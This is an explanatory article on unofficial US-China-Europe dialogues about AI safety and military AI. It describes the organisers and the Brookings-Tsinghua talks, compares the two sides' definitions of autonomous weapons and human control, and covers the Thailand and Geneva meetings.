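# Unofficial dialogue on AI safety between China, the United States and Europe, and the organisations that arrange it

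## What unofficial dialogue is and how it is meant to work

Since about 2019, scientists, former officials and company staff from China, the United States and Europe have met in private to discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They do not negotiate for their governments, and their agreements are not binding. Each meeting has an intermediary, an organisation that selects the participants, agenda and venue and carries ideas between the sides. Some talks cover military uses of AI. Others cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

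Supporters think such talks can prepare rules that rival governments and companies would later follow, even while the governments are barely speaking. Many people doubt this. Ryan Hass, a former US official, says on *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, that he has encountered scepticism about unofficial dialogue both in government and since leaving.

### The three tracks

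Diplomats sort talks into numbered tracks. Track one talks are official, so participants speak for their governments and can commit them. The American and Chinese governments held one such meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Track two is unofficial talk between private experts, many of them former officials. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) defines it, following a practitioner's handbook by Jones, as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that aims to develop strategies, influence opinion and organise resources in ways that might help resolve a conflict. A conflict in this sense exists whenever two groups think their interests are incompatible, even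 if there is no violence. Participants may have close contacts in government, but everyone understands that they speak for themselves. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, people use this format because it lets them explore ideas that their governments "may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public".

The line between private expert and official is less clear on the Chinese side. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to be closer to their government, on average, than American participants. They cited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which was then both a leading model developer and a quasi-government body funded by the central and municipal governments. An American who hears a Beijing researcher endorse a safety measure therefore has to guess whether the researcher is giving a personal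 opinion or saying something they have permission to say.

Track 1.5 dialogues bring together serving officials and private experts. They still count as unofficial, as IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* notes, and Guest and colleagues add that the officials take part in an unofficial capacity. One current example is the dialogue between the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which handles the Party's foreign relations. It began in 2023, met again in June 2024, and held its third meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that about 40 people attended, including Chinese scholars and officials from central departments and local governments, and Americans from "strategic and business circles" such as John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board. By that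 account, the serving officials were mostly or entirely Chinese.

AI was on the agenda of the August meeting, alongside trade and political trust. It is hard to tell how far the discussion went. Global Times, which relied on the International Department's own release and on state television, mentions no specific AI proposal, and MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) also drew on state television. The format did give the American delegates access to Wang Huning, one of China's most senior leaders, who received them the day before. That access comes with some formality. Liu Haixing, the head of the International Department, used his address to restate Beijing's general line on relations with Washington.

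### A track-two meeting, step by step

Guest and colleagues assembled the fullest account of how a track-two meeting on AI safety should run. They drew on Cold War precedents, handbooks on track-two diplomacy and what they describe as their own limited experience of such dialogues. The handbooks mostly deal with violent conflicts, often inside a single country, so their lessons apply only roughly to AI safety.

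An unofficial dialogue first needs a convenor that both sides regard as fair, since people who suspect bias stay away, or come and then ignore the results. This is one reason organisers favour Singapore and Switzerland, which have tolerable relations with both the United States and China. A facilitator who hides a motive for taking on the job can wreck the meeting when the motive comes out.

A dialogue also needs a funder, whose reputation affects how people see it. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which run a long-standing dialogue on AI and national security, received funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation and none from either government, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Private money keeps a dialogue independent of official relations, but does not make it look neutral to outsiders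 if the donor has known political sympathies.

The choice of participants probably matters most, and it was a weakness of the early AI dialogues. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, observed that most participants were foreign-policy and military professionals, with few scientists or company staff. Such a group can discuss escalation in the Taiwan Strait competently, but is less able to judge whether a proposed test for a dangerous model would work. Organisers also have to decide how many participants to replace each time, since a stable group builds trust but a changing one spreads contacts more widely. Participants can also overestimate one another's influence. If a researcher speaks warmly of a safety measure and her employer then does the opposite, colleagues abroad may feel deceived, even though she had no say in the decision.

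Most meetings run under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy who attended several such meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people speak more candidly and feel no need to reach a consensus for publication. The rule also makes participants less accountable, because outsiders cannot check whether they later acted on what they conceded in the meeting. Secrecy itself also breeds suspicion. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate. Some organisers also withhold the list of attendees from the public, though Guest and colleagues think hiding it from governments would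 be neither possible nor desirable.

The usual mistake in setting an agenda is to make it too broad. If a meeting covers every harm from AI, each gets only an hour of general discussion. The handbooks recommend a "problem-solving workshop", where participants analyse a shared problem before anyone proposes a remedy, because people who arrive with positions tend to recite them. A commentary in China-US Focus on military AI reports that participants in past expert exchanges clarified terms, worked through case studies and ran simulations, and it rates the simulations as especially valuable. Technical topics are easier to discuss than political ones because they more often have a right answer, but they also raise the risk that participants pass on know-how that a rival could use.

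After the meeting, the organisers either write a private report or publish a statement. Guest and colleagues argue for publishing. Developers in both countries might be willing to accept a costly safety measure, but neither side will act if each believes the other would refuse. A public statement signed by experts from both countries can weaken that belief among people who would never see a private report. However, a statement that everyone can sign publicly is likely to be vaguer than what people said in the meeting.

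The last step is briefing officials, which can fail for several reasons. Officials may see the dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy. They may not be interested; some participants told NPR that the Trump administration engaged less with these dialogues than its predecessors did. Or the proposals may require more than governments can deliver. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. People active in track-two work on AI safety were more optimistic about nearly every topic than people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues. The latter group thought only nuclear risk and the use of new models to close security holes in open-source software had a better-than-even chance of a productive dialogue. The poll was informal, but it suggests that proposals that track-two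 participants consider ready for official talks can still seem hopeless to the people who would have to negotiate them.

### How private talk could change policy

An unofficial meeting might affect what a state or a company does in three ways. Participants may change their minds and take the new view home, they may later hold office, or their proposals may reach current officials. The evidence for these varies greatly in quality.

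The evidence that these talks change minds is mostly testimony. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and a regular in talks on military AI, told NPR that his Chinese counterparts used to hang back as the weaker party but now call AI too important not to discuss. Sacks heard "a sense of shared vulnerability". Both may well be right, but Shanahan himself connects the shift with advancing technology and clearer risks, which the Chinese participants could have observed without meeting any Americans. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, makes the more modest claim that the talks show each side how the other thinks and might react, which is useful even if nobody is persuaded.

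Unofficial dialogue is also meant to influence policy through participants who later take government office, but this effect is slow and hard to trace. The careers known here tend to run the other way, from government to dialogue. Sarah Beran handled China at the National Security Council under President Biden and in 2026 was about to lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several track-two dialogues. Fu Ying, who urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Former officials bring contacts and a sense of what their old ministries could accept, but their careers do not show that attending a dialogue influenced anyone who governed afterwards.

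Of the ways unofficial dialogue is meant to work, passing proposals to officials has the best-documented case, though the case is unusual because the proposals came from a government. After China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beran's team used track-two meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Private experts gave the team a low-risk place to test these ideas. The team then took them back into official channels and negotiated on them, and the two presidents agreed in 2023 to restart the talks.

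In 2024, Biden and Xi reached an understanding that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan believes that only years of quiet track-two work made this possible. He took part in that work, and there is no way to test whether the understanding would have been reached without it. ITU also says that consensus statements from unofficial meetings informed later official negotiations, though they could have done so without changing the result.

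Experts also influence policy at home by publishing, even when no official receives a proposal from a dialogue. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, collected Chinese scholars' suggestions around the presidents' meeting of May 2026. These included technical exchanges on safety evaluation and ways for the two sides to communicate about AI incidents. The newsletter said that these views are not government policy but "help shape the domestic debate".

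People disagree about what keeps a dialogue going. Guest and colleagues put great weight on personal trust. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of its talks with Tsinghua to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", since both governments saw that AI could make unintended escalation more likely. If Brookings is right, warm relations between participants are secondary, and a dialogue will fade once either government stops seeing a use for it. Kennedy's remark that track-two talks need some official support on both sides is consistent with this view.

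### The Pugwash precedent

People who defend these dialogues often have the Pugwash Conferences in mind. From 1957, these meetings brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms control. The organisers believed that people meeting as scientists could set aside national and ideological loyalties for a time, and so bridge a divide that politicians could not.

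The historians Kraft and Sachse, whose work Guest and colleagues summarise, treat this belief as a myth, though a productive one. Participants could not give up their national allegiance, but the idea of a scientific community gave them a second loyalty. Though fragile and intermittent, it may have preserved enough goodwill for the project to survive periods of open hostility. Other scholars go further and argue that international networks of experts helped advance nuclear arms control, though Guest and colleagues say only that they seem to have done so.

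The conferences also had trouble getting people to listen. Pugwash took a lot of money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans considered soft on communism, and this appears to have damaged its credibility in the United States. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Elsewhere, people ignored Pugwash because they found it too anti-communist. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than American ones did, much as Chinese participants do now. Pugwash is therefore better evidence that unofficial dialogue can last than that it leads to treaties. It also shows that even an honest discussion can lose its audience because of who funds it.

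### Four kinds of intermediary, and a count

Think tanks mostly work through former officials and policy scholars, and their strength is that governments already read their work. Examples include Brookings, the Asia Society and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Scientific forums gather researchers whose authority comes from their technical standing. The main example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum convenes and which usually produce a public declaration. Private mediators come from conflict resolution or consultancy. They bring wary parties together, for a fee or for free, and can bring in companies that would hesitate to attend a meeting run by a rival country's institute. Advisory organisations also work between meetings. One is Concordia AI, which Kwan Yee Ng describes in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise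 for AI safety and governance. Besides attending meetings, it publishes in English on Chinese policy and briefs foreign institutions. These categories overlap, and one meeting may involve two or three of them.

The number of such dialogues depends on who counts them and what they include. Kimmel, writing in September 2026, cites a Concordia AI count of 12 track-two dialogues between China and the West, but gives no list or date for it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the organisation published a new edition of its yearly survey in July 2026. The count may come from that edition, but this is a guess.

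Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China*, dated 14 May 2024, gives an earlier and clearer count. It found 8 track 1.5 and track two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, of which only 2 focused on frontier AI safety. It also counted more than 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone. The 8 dialogues it found and Kimmel's 12 do not show a trend, because Kimmel refers only to track two and may cover a different period. Neither number measures how often the groups meet or whether anyone listens to them.

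### One Chinese word for safety and security

Any joint text has to exist in two languages, and its central term has no exact translation because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's 2024 survey uses "safety" to mean protection against broad harm from AI systems, through accidents or misuse, and "security" to mean protection of the systems themselves from attack and compromise. Where the meaning in a Chinese source is ambiguous, the survey translates *anquan* as "safety/security".

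Suppose a joint statement commits both sides to strengthen the *anquan* of frontier models, and the English version says "safety". An American researcher will probably expect tests for loss of control. A Chinese regulator could meet the same commitment with rules on data protection or political content. For example, China's first national standard on generative AI, which a government standards committee finalised in February 2024, requires developers to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, of which 96% must comply with the content rules. It mentions deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as long-term risks but sets no concrete measures for them.

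Names also change in translation. The China AI Safety and Development Association was launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its Chinese name puts development before *anquan* and identifies it as a research network.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but argues that key parts of the Chinese state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". On that view, a loosely worded joint text could lend foreign approval to censorship. The ambiguity also causes concern in China, where Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned that "AI security" should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

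"Controllable" is also ambiguous. When Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", a listener from the AI safety field could take him to mean that people must be able to stop an AI system. Kimmel points out that such words can also refer to protecting domestic technology and national security against foreign threats. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) likewise stresses the term's many meanings and its long history in Chinese technology policy.

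The gap in substance may be narrowing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) still found Chinese regulators focused mainly on information security and content, and predicted that proposals about loss of control would make little progress with them. But the Sinica discussion described China's safety researchers as moving from bias and deepfakes towards weapons risks and loss of control, and in September 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had itself flagged loss of control. To address the language problem, Brookings and Tsinghua published a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions in August 2024, and have since updated it. The glossary does not change either country's policies, but it helps each side understand what the other means.

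### Four stages of a shared norm

A shared norm is a rule of conduct that more than one side accepts. People use the phrase for anything from friendly wording in a document to a restraint that works in practice, so it helps to separate the stages.

The first stage is common wording, when experts on more than one side use the same terms for the same thing, and a text in both languages shows it. The next is public statement, when named people or institutions say on the record that a rule should hold. Adoption follows when a body with power over the conduct writes the rule into its own policy. That body may be a government, or a company with a risk management framework, which sets out how the company tests its models and what it does when one crosses a danger threshold. The last stage is compliance, when the body follows the rule even if that means giving something up, and outsiders can find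 out whether it did.

Agreements between the American and Chinese governments have broken down late in this sequence. In 2015 the two governments declared that neither would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. The two militaries also had an emergency telephone link, but when the US defence secretary tried to use it during the 2023 spy-balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

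The later stages can also come about without dialogue. A Chinese developer may start testing for biological misuse because a regulator in Beijing demands it, and an American developer may do so because its lawyers demand it. Both would then be following the same rule, but an unofficial meeting could be credited with it only if someone can show that the people who adopted the rule got the idea from the meeting, directly or through others.

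## The Brookings-Tsinghua talks on military AI

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security. The talks began with AI-enabled weapons and the accidental wars they might start. They have since expanded to loss of control and the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups.

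Chris Meserole, one of the founders, explained the idea behind the talks in a 2025 Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. Around 2018, people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race, partly because AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had beaten the best human players. Meserole feared that without a channel of communication each side would misread what the other was building. He also argued that useful norms in nuclear non-proliferation emerged between two countries before reaching the rest of the world, so a dialogue on AI should start with the two leading powers.

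Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, traced the talks to July 2019, when the centre held a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum. Afterwards Brookings asked Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could hold their own dialogue. The first round took place three months later.

### Fourteen rounds

The teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online that October (Fu and Allen, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, 2020). They had held nine rounds by February 2024 and fourteen by February 2026, when over 40 people took part in Munich (CISS, 2026). The thirteenth round took place in Dubai (CISS, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025). The American organisers wrote in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Brookings, April 2024) that the teams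 meet in neutral countries. This is only loosely true, since the first round was in Beijing and Germany is an American ally.

Rounds four to eight took place between late 2020 and early 2024, a period that includes China's suspension of military talks with the United States. The work continued during the suspension. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, joined the terminology group in September 2023, two months before Presidents Biden and Xi met to repair relations. But Xiao said that each new set of sanctions made the talks harder, and that tension between the two countries had limited what the teams achieved.

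John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, helped lead the early rounds as president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, later headed the American delegation. Fu Ying led the Chinese side, according to Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. Xiao has attended from the beginning. By 2025 she could draw on nearly 30 Chinese experts, not all of whom attend every round.

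Few of the known participants build AI systems. CISS credits 14 people with writing its first glossary, and only one of them holds a post in a technical department. Early AI dialogues drew the complaint that they had too few scientists and company staff, and it applies to these talks too.

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the dialogue, and Fu and Allen also listed both among its organisers. Berggruen publishes Noema, the magazine where Fu and Allen's essays first appeared. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, gave the opening speech at the 2025 webinar. He wants armies to use AI to spare civilians and aim only at military targets and decision-makers, under the slogan "no harm to citizens". Kahl, introducing him, stressed that Brookings remains independent.

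According to Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, the two institutions also invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. The observers bring the talks closer to track 1.5, though both institutions call them track two.

### Memos, games and glossaries

The teams published nothing for the first fourteen months, which took some pressure off the participants. They had also met twice in person before the pandemic, and Meserole thinks the dinners and side conversations at those meetings helped the group through its online rounds.

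Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos setting out how it understood the technology. Meserole thought the most useful ones dealt with failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong. If American planners believe Chinese engineers do not realise that an image-recognition system can mistake a bus for a missile launcher, they will expect China to deploy such systems early and without safeguards, and will feel pressure to cut corners themselves. If Chinese experts then describe this failure in a memo, the Americans have less reason to rush, though they still have some, because China could understand the danger and accept it anyway.

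Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, introduced crisis scenarios. They began as short hypotheticals meant to get participants away from their prepared lines, and even the first attempt included nuclear weapons. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country was China and which was the United States. The two sides took turns choosing the subject, and she found that the choices showed what each side feared most. At in-person rounds, Americans and Chinese also played on mixed teams, working through conflicts in which an AI error led to unintended escalation. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on cybersecurity, recalled players repeatedly insisting that a human stay in the loop.

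The games have a built-in bias. Schneider said she used them to bring out dangers the countries share, although they also exposed disagreements. A scenario with anonymous countries and an accident leaves out the hardest part of a real crisis, which is that the injured side may not believe it was an accident.

The third method was to compare definitions. Xiao was encouraged by the five recognised nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. Brookings and CISS chose an easier format. In their parallel glossaries of August 2024, each team writes its own definitions, using its government's documents where it can. They had compared the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", at the ninth round in Munich that February.

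Brookings explained in 2024 that the teams wanted to compare each government's definitions, and that a shared definition would have been a lowest common denominator. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) complained, correctly, that the dialogue had still not finalised a mutually agreed glossary, but the teams had not been trying to write one. Forrest's description of the result as a "common glossary" is misleading because the glossaries have not produced common wording.

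Later rounds discussed risks from AI in general. At the twelfth, in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 risk-related terms and each defined nine of them, as CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has since updated, defines an existential risk as an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population or wreck half its infrastructure. AI safety researchers usually mean human extinction or something equally final. The teams were still clarifying the meaning of "loss of control" at the rounds of November 2025 and February 2026.

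### One drone, two sets of definitions

The two glossaries differ most usefully on autonomous weapons. The American experts adopt the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it. The Pentagon does not ban such weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

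The Chinese experts, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), rely on a paper that their government submitted to United Nations talks in 2022. The paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five features:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
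- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond what people expected.

A drone that circles over a battlefield, identifies enemy radar stations and attacks them without human approval is an autonomous weapon by the American definition, so the Pentagon's rule on human judgement applies. If an operator can call it off and its software does not change during the flight, it has only one or two of the five features on the Chinese list, so it is not unacceptable by that standard. If both governments banned unacceptable autonomous weapons in the Chinese sense, both could keep the drone. They could also keep almost any other autonomous weapon, since few commanders want one that they cannot switch off and that kills at random.

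The Chinese experts define "meaningful human control" more strictly than the American experts do. The American definition has three conditions: operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, they know enough about the target and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful, and the weapon is properly tested and the operators properly trained. An officer who launched the drone with good knowledge of the area might meet all three. CISS notes that the phrase is not an official military term, but its experts take it to mean that humans give confirmation at the critical steps, including just before a strike. The drone does not meet this definition because nobody confirms the individual attack.

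An American negotiator could therefore draw opposite conclusions about China from the same glossary. The government's paper would restrict very few weapons, while the scholars' interpretation would restrict many, but only the government's paper has official standing. The American wording is also vague. Modern Diplomacy points out that "appropriate" leaves plenty of room for argument about how much human judgement is enough.

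The teams also differ on how far AI is likely to go. In January 2025, Lu doubted that existing methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking. Dong thought Chinese companies concentrated on practical applications partly because their investors wanted quick returns. Xiao added that Chinese experts argue fiercely among themselves about how far AI will advance. Schneider thought the label mattered less than leaders' beliefs, since a leader who thinks an AI system is good enough may let it make strategic decisions, whether or not it is.

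### Parallel papers on an AI-driven crisis

The teams also write policy papers side by side. The most detailed example begins with *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, in which Melanie Sisson, a member of the American delegation, models how AI could cause a military crisis. Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao of CISS respond to her model. Sisson divides such a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. For instance, an AI system might misread a natural signal as an attack, and a military platform might then act on the error and do damage. The injured state responds, perhaps with AI-enabled weapons of its own, which can also fail and start the cycle again.

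Governments cannot guard against every failure, so Sisson asks how they should choose which to tackle first. The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-driven crisis. Governments could instead count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause trouble, or start with the systems closest to military use. Sun agrees that the probabilities cannot be calculated. He would begin with mature systems while watching for less mature ones that advance suddenly. He also warns that in many weapons officially under human supervision, the human merely approves what the machine has already decided.

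Kahl doubts that the two governments could verify an agreement. The same software may run on civilian and military networks, and an outsider can barely distinguish a drone that uses AI from one that does not. Inspections close enough to verify compliance would reveal secrets. He therefore prefers steps that would be worth taking even without verification, such as an exchange of testing principles or advance notice of exercises with drone swarms.

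Xiao spends most of her response on the relationship between the two countries. She describes a security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe, and lists American export controls among the causes. She and Sun both call for "red lines", but Sun means military uses of AI that nobody may adopt, while Xiao means sensitive subjects on which the two countries cannot cooperate, marked off so that exchanges can go ahead on everything else.

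### What the dialogue has proposed, and how far it got

Both teams have endorsed some of the public proposals, while others come from one side or from a single author. The table shows how far each proposal has moved towards becoming a shared norm.

| Proposal | Who backed it | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled weapons must follow international law, including the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force | Both teams, 2020 | Public statement by both governments. The law itself is older than the dialogue |
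| AI-enabled weapons must operate under appropriate human oversight or control | Both teams, 2020 | Public statement by both governments, and adoption in a Pentagon directive that dates from 2012 |
| Humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons | Both teams, by April 2024 | Public statement by both presidents in November 2024 |
| A five-level scale of weapon autonomy | Chinese team, 2020 | No common wording |
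| Advance notice of military AI activity | Kahl, for exercises; Sun, for deployments | No common wording |
| Human authorisation before any weapon fires in peacetime encounters | Kahl | No common wording |
| A pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and communications | Kahl | No common wording |

The most general proposals got furthest, and many countries outside the dialogue accept them too. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute told the South China Morning Post that states broadly agree on the law of war, human control over force and keeping AI out of nuclear command. Beijing has found more specific texts harder to accept. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China endorsed a declaration on military AI at an international summit in 2023, but at the next summit in 2024 it abstained from the more practical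 "Blueprint for Action", which the United States signed.

The nuclear principle came to the dialogue relatively late. It was not among the three points both teams affirmed in 2020, but Brookings listed it as a shared understanding in April 2024, seven months before the presidents' pledge. The origin of that pledge is disputed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that the pledge was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's.

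The principle is also narrower than it may sound, because a human could make the final decision while relying on an AI system that detects the attack and recommends the response. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes an essay in which Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes looking for limits within those systems that both sides can accept, and using track-two talks to discuss whether the principle should cover other strategic weapons. He recommends that official military talks build on principles the two sides already share before any technical cooperation. Kahl's list of concrete measures may therefore have to wait, even if Chinese experts find parts of it reasonable.

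### What seven years taught the participants

Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, a former official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked back on the dialogue in a podcast that Brookings recorded in Geneva in July 2026. Hass described progress as "very jagged", with some rounds seeming to achieve nothing before the talks suddenly became more productive. If that is right, one disappointing meeting is a poor reason to end a dialogue, though organisers could also use this reasoning to excuse repeated disappointing meetings.

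Edelman was describing the two governments when he claimed that mutual interest, not trust, kept the dialogue going. Several participants described trust among the experts. Meserole spoke of a "high trust" setting, and Xiao thought the experts had built both understanding and trust. Xiao and Edelman disagree about whether governments need trust too. In her response to Sisson, Xiao called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" for confidence-building measures on AI. Edelman thinks governments can make progress without it, as Washington and Moscow sometimes did during the Cold War. His view fits the history of the dialogue better, since the two teams kept meeting while official relations worsened. But talking takes much less trust than letting a rival inspect weapons, so Xiao could still be right about the more demanding measures.

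Edelman values track two partly because it gives people time to think. Officials cannot spend 100 hours on one dialogue or write 50-page studies of every issue. They can also disown whatever the experts come up with. He also heard people in Beijing say that the technology was moving too fast for their government to keep up, which struck him as an important admission.

Hass called the official talks of May 2024 "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two governments with different expectations of the agenda. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, who turned the discussion towards politics and trade. Weeks earlier, Brookings had published a list of suitable topics, including unintended escalation, attacks on critical infrastructure and deepfakes. After nine rounds, the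 experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had a workable agenda to offer, but they could not make the two governments prepare for the same agenda.

### The meeting in Thailand

Around the time of those official talks, another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with two American participants, the retired general Jack Shanahan and an anonymous former senior official, but does not name the organiser.

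The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation based in Geneva, is the most likely candidate. Shanahan said that when he joined, around 2020, the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and later moved on to testing. The Centre's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* is a draft that came out of two years of consultation with Chinese, American and other experts. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, then published model practices for testing military AI (CNAS 2024). These came from a track-two process with a similar three-part membership and a purpose described in nearly the same words. The subjects and dates fit the Thailand group well, but the link is an inference.

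The American participants went to Thailand hoping to finalise standards for test and evaluation, the checks a military makes before it uses a system in the field. They had met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to report back. Their next topic was whether generative AI could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons.

One of the group's exercises shows why its members thought principles were not enough. A weapon from "Green-Land" hits an aircraft from "Blue-Land" and kills the pilot. Green-Land says its algorithm malfunctioned. The participants quickly agreed that, with relations as tense as those between Washington and Beijing, nobody would believe that explanation. To make it credible, Green-Land would need to have shown in advance how it tests its weapons. After the incident, it would need to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until the fault was fixed.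 Since neither country would let the other run the investigation, the group worked on a standard that each could follow at home.

The anonymous American also recalled a Chinese official proposing a 75% safety level for weapons and then asking whether the cost was "one dead American". The official may have been joking, but two sides can easily agree that weapons should be safe while having very different failure rates in mind.

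Both groups found that translation hid real differences. Shanahan remembered Americans saying "system" where the Chinese said "platform", and the two sides only understood how much they differed when they wrote down their definitions. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams have published more about their concepts, whereas the Thailand group tried to write instructions that a weapons tester could use. According to China-US Focus, unofficial talks on military AI will probably be most productive when they concentrate on practice rather than principles. The Green-Land exercise supports that view, although a standard for testers only matters if the two militaries adopt it.

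### Who can speak for the armed forces

One objection to all these talks is that the Chinese participants cannot make commitments on behalf of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to a Small Wars Journal commentary on international discussions of military AI, a country cannot credibly signal how it will use its weapons unless the people responsible for the policy and those who use the weapons take part.

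At the 2025 webinar, a journalist asked how the two countries' military approaches compared. Schneider replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military. She added that the United States had already published its policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable statements from China. So a Chinese participant can check an American's account against a Pentagon directive, while an American often has little more than a Chinese scholar's word.

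The Chinese team has military connections. Two staff members of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels who used to work at the PLA's National Defense University helped write the CISS glossary. They probably know what the armed forces would find acceptable and can take ideas back to colleagues, but that doesn't give them authority over what a commander does.

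Edelman argues that the lack of authority makes the format useful, because the governments keep "total deniability" and can take up an idea or drop it. But when Lu told the webinar that China was holding back from an arms race in military AI, his listeners could not tell whether the PLA would have said the same.

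## Private mediators and consultancies between AI companies and Chinese experts

The talks on military AI involved few people who build AI systems. By contrast, a private mediator brought staff of leading American and Canadian AI companies to Geneva in 2023 to meet Chinese experts. The Financial Times revealed the meetings on 11 January 2024. They remain the best-known case of frontier companies taking part directly in unofficial talks with China, but almost everything public about them comes from that article, which relied heavily on unnamed participants.

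### The Geneva meetings of 2023

The Shaikh Group, a mediation firm that mostly works on the Middle East, convened two meetings, in July and October 2023. Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met people from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions, which nobody has named. Outlets in several countries repeated these facts, but they all drew on the Financial Times, so they do not independently confirm its report.

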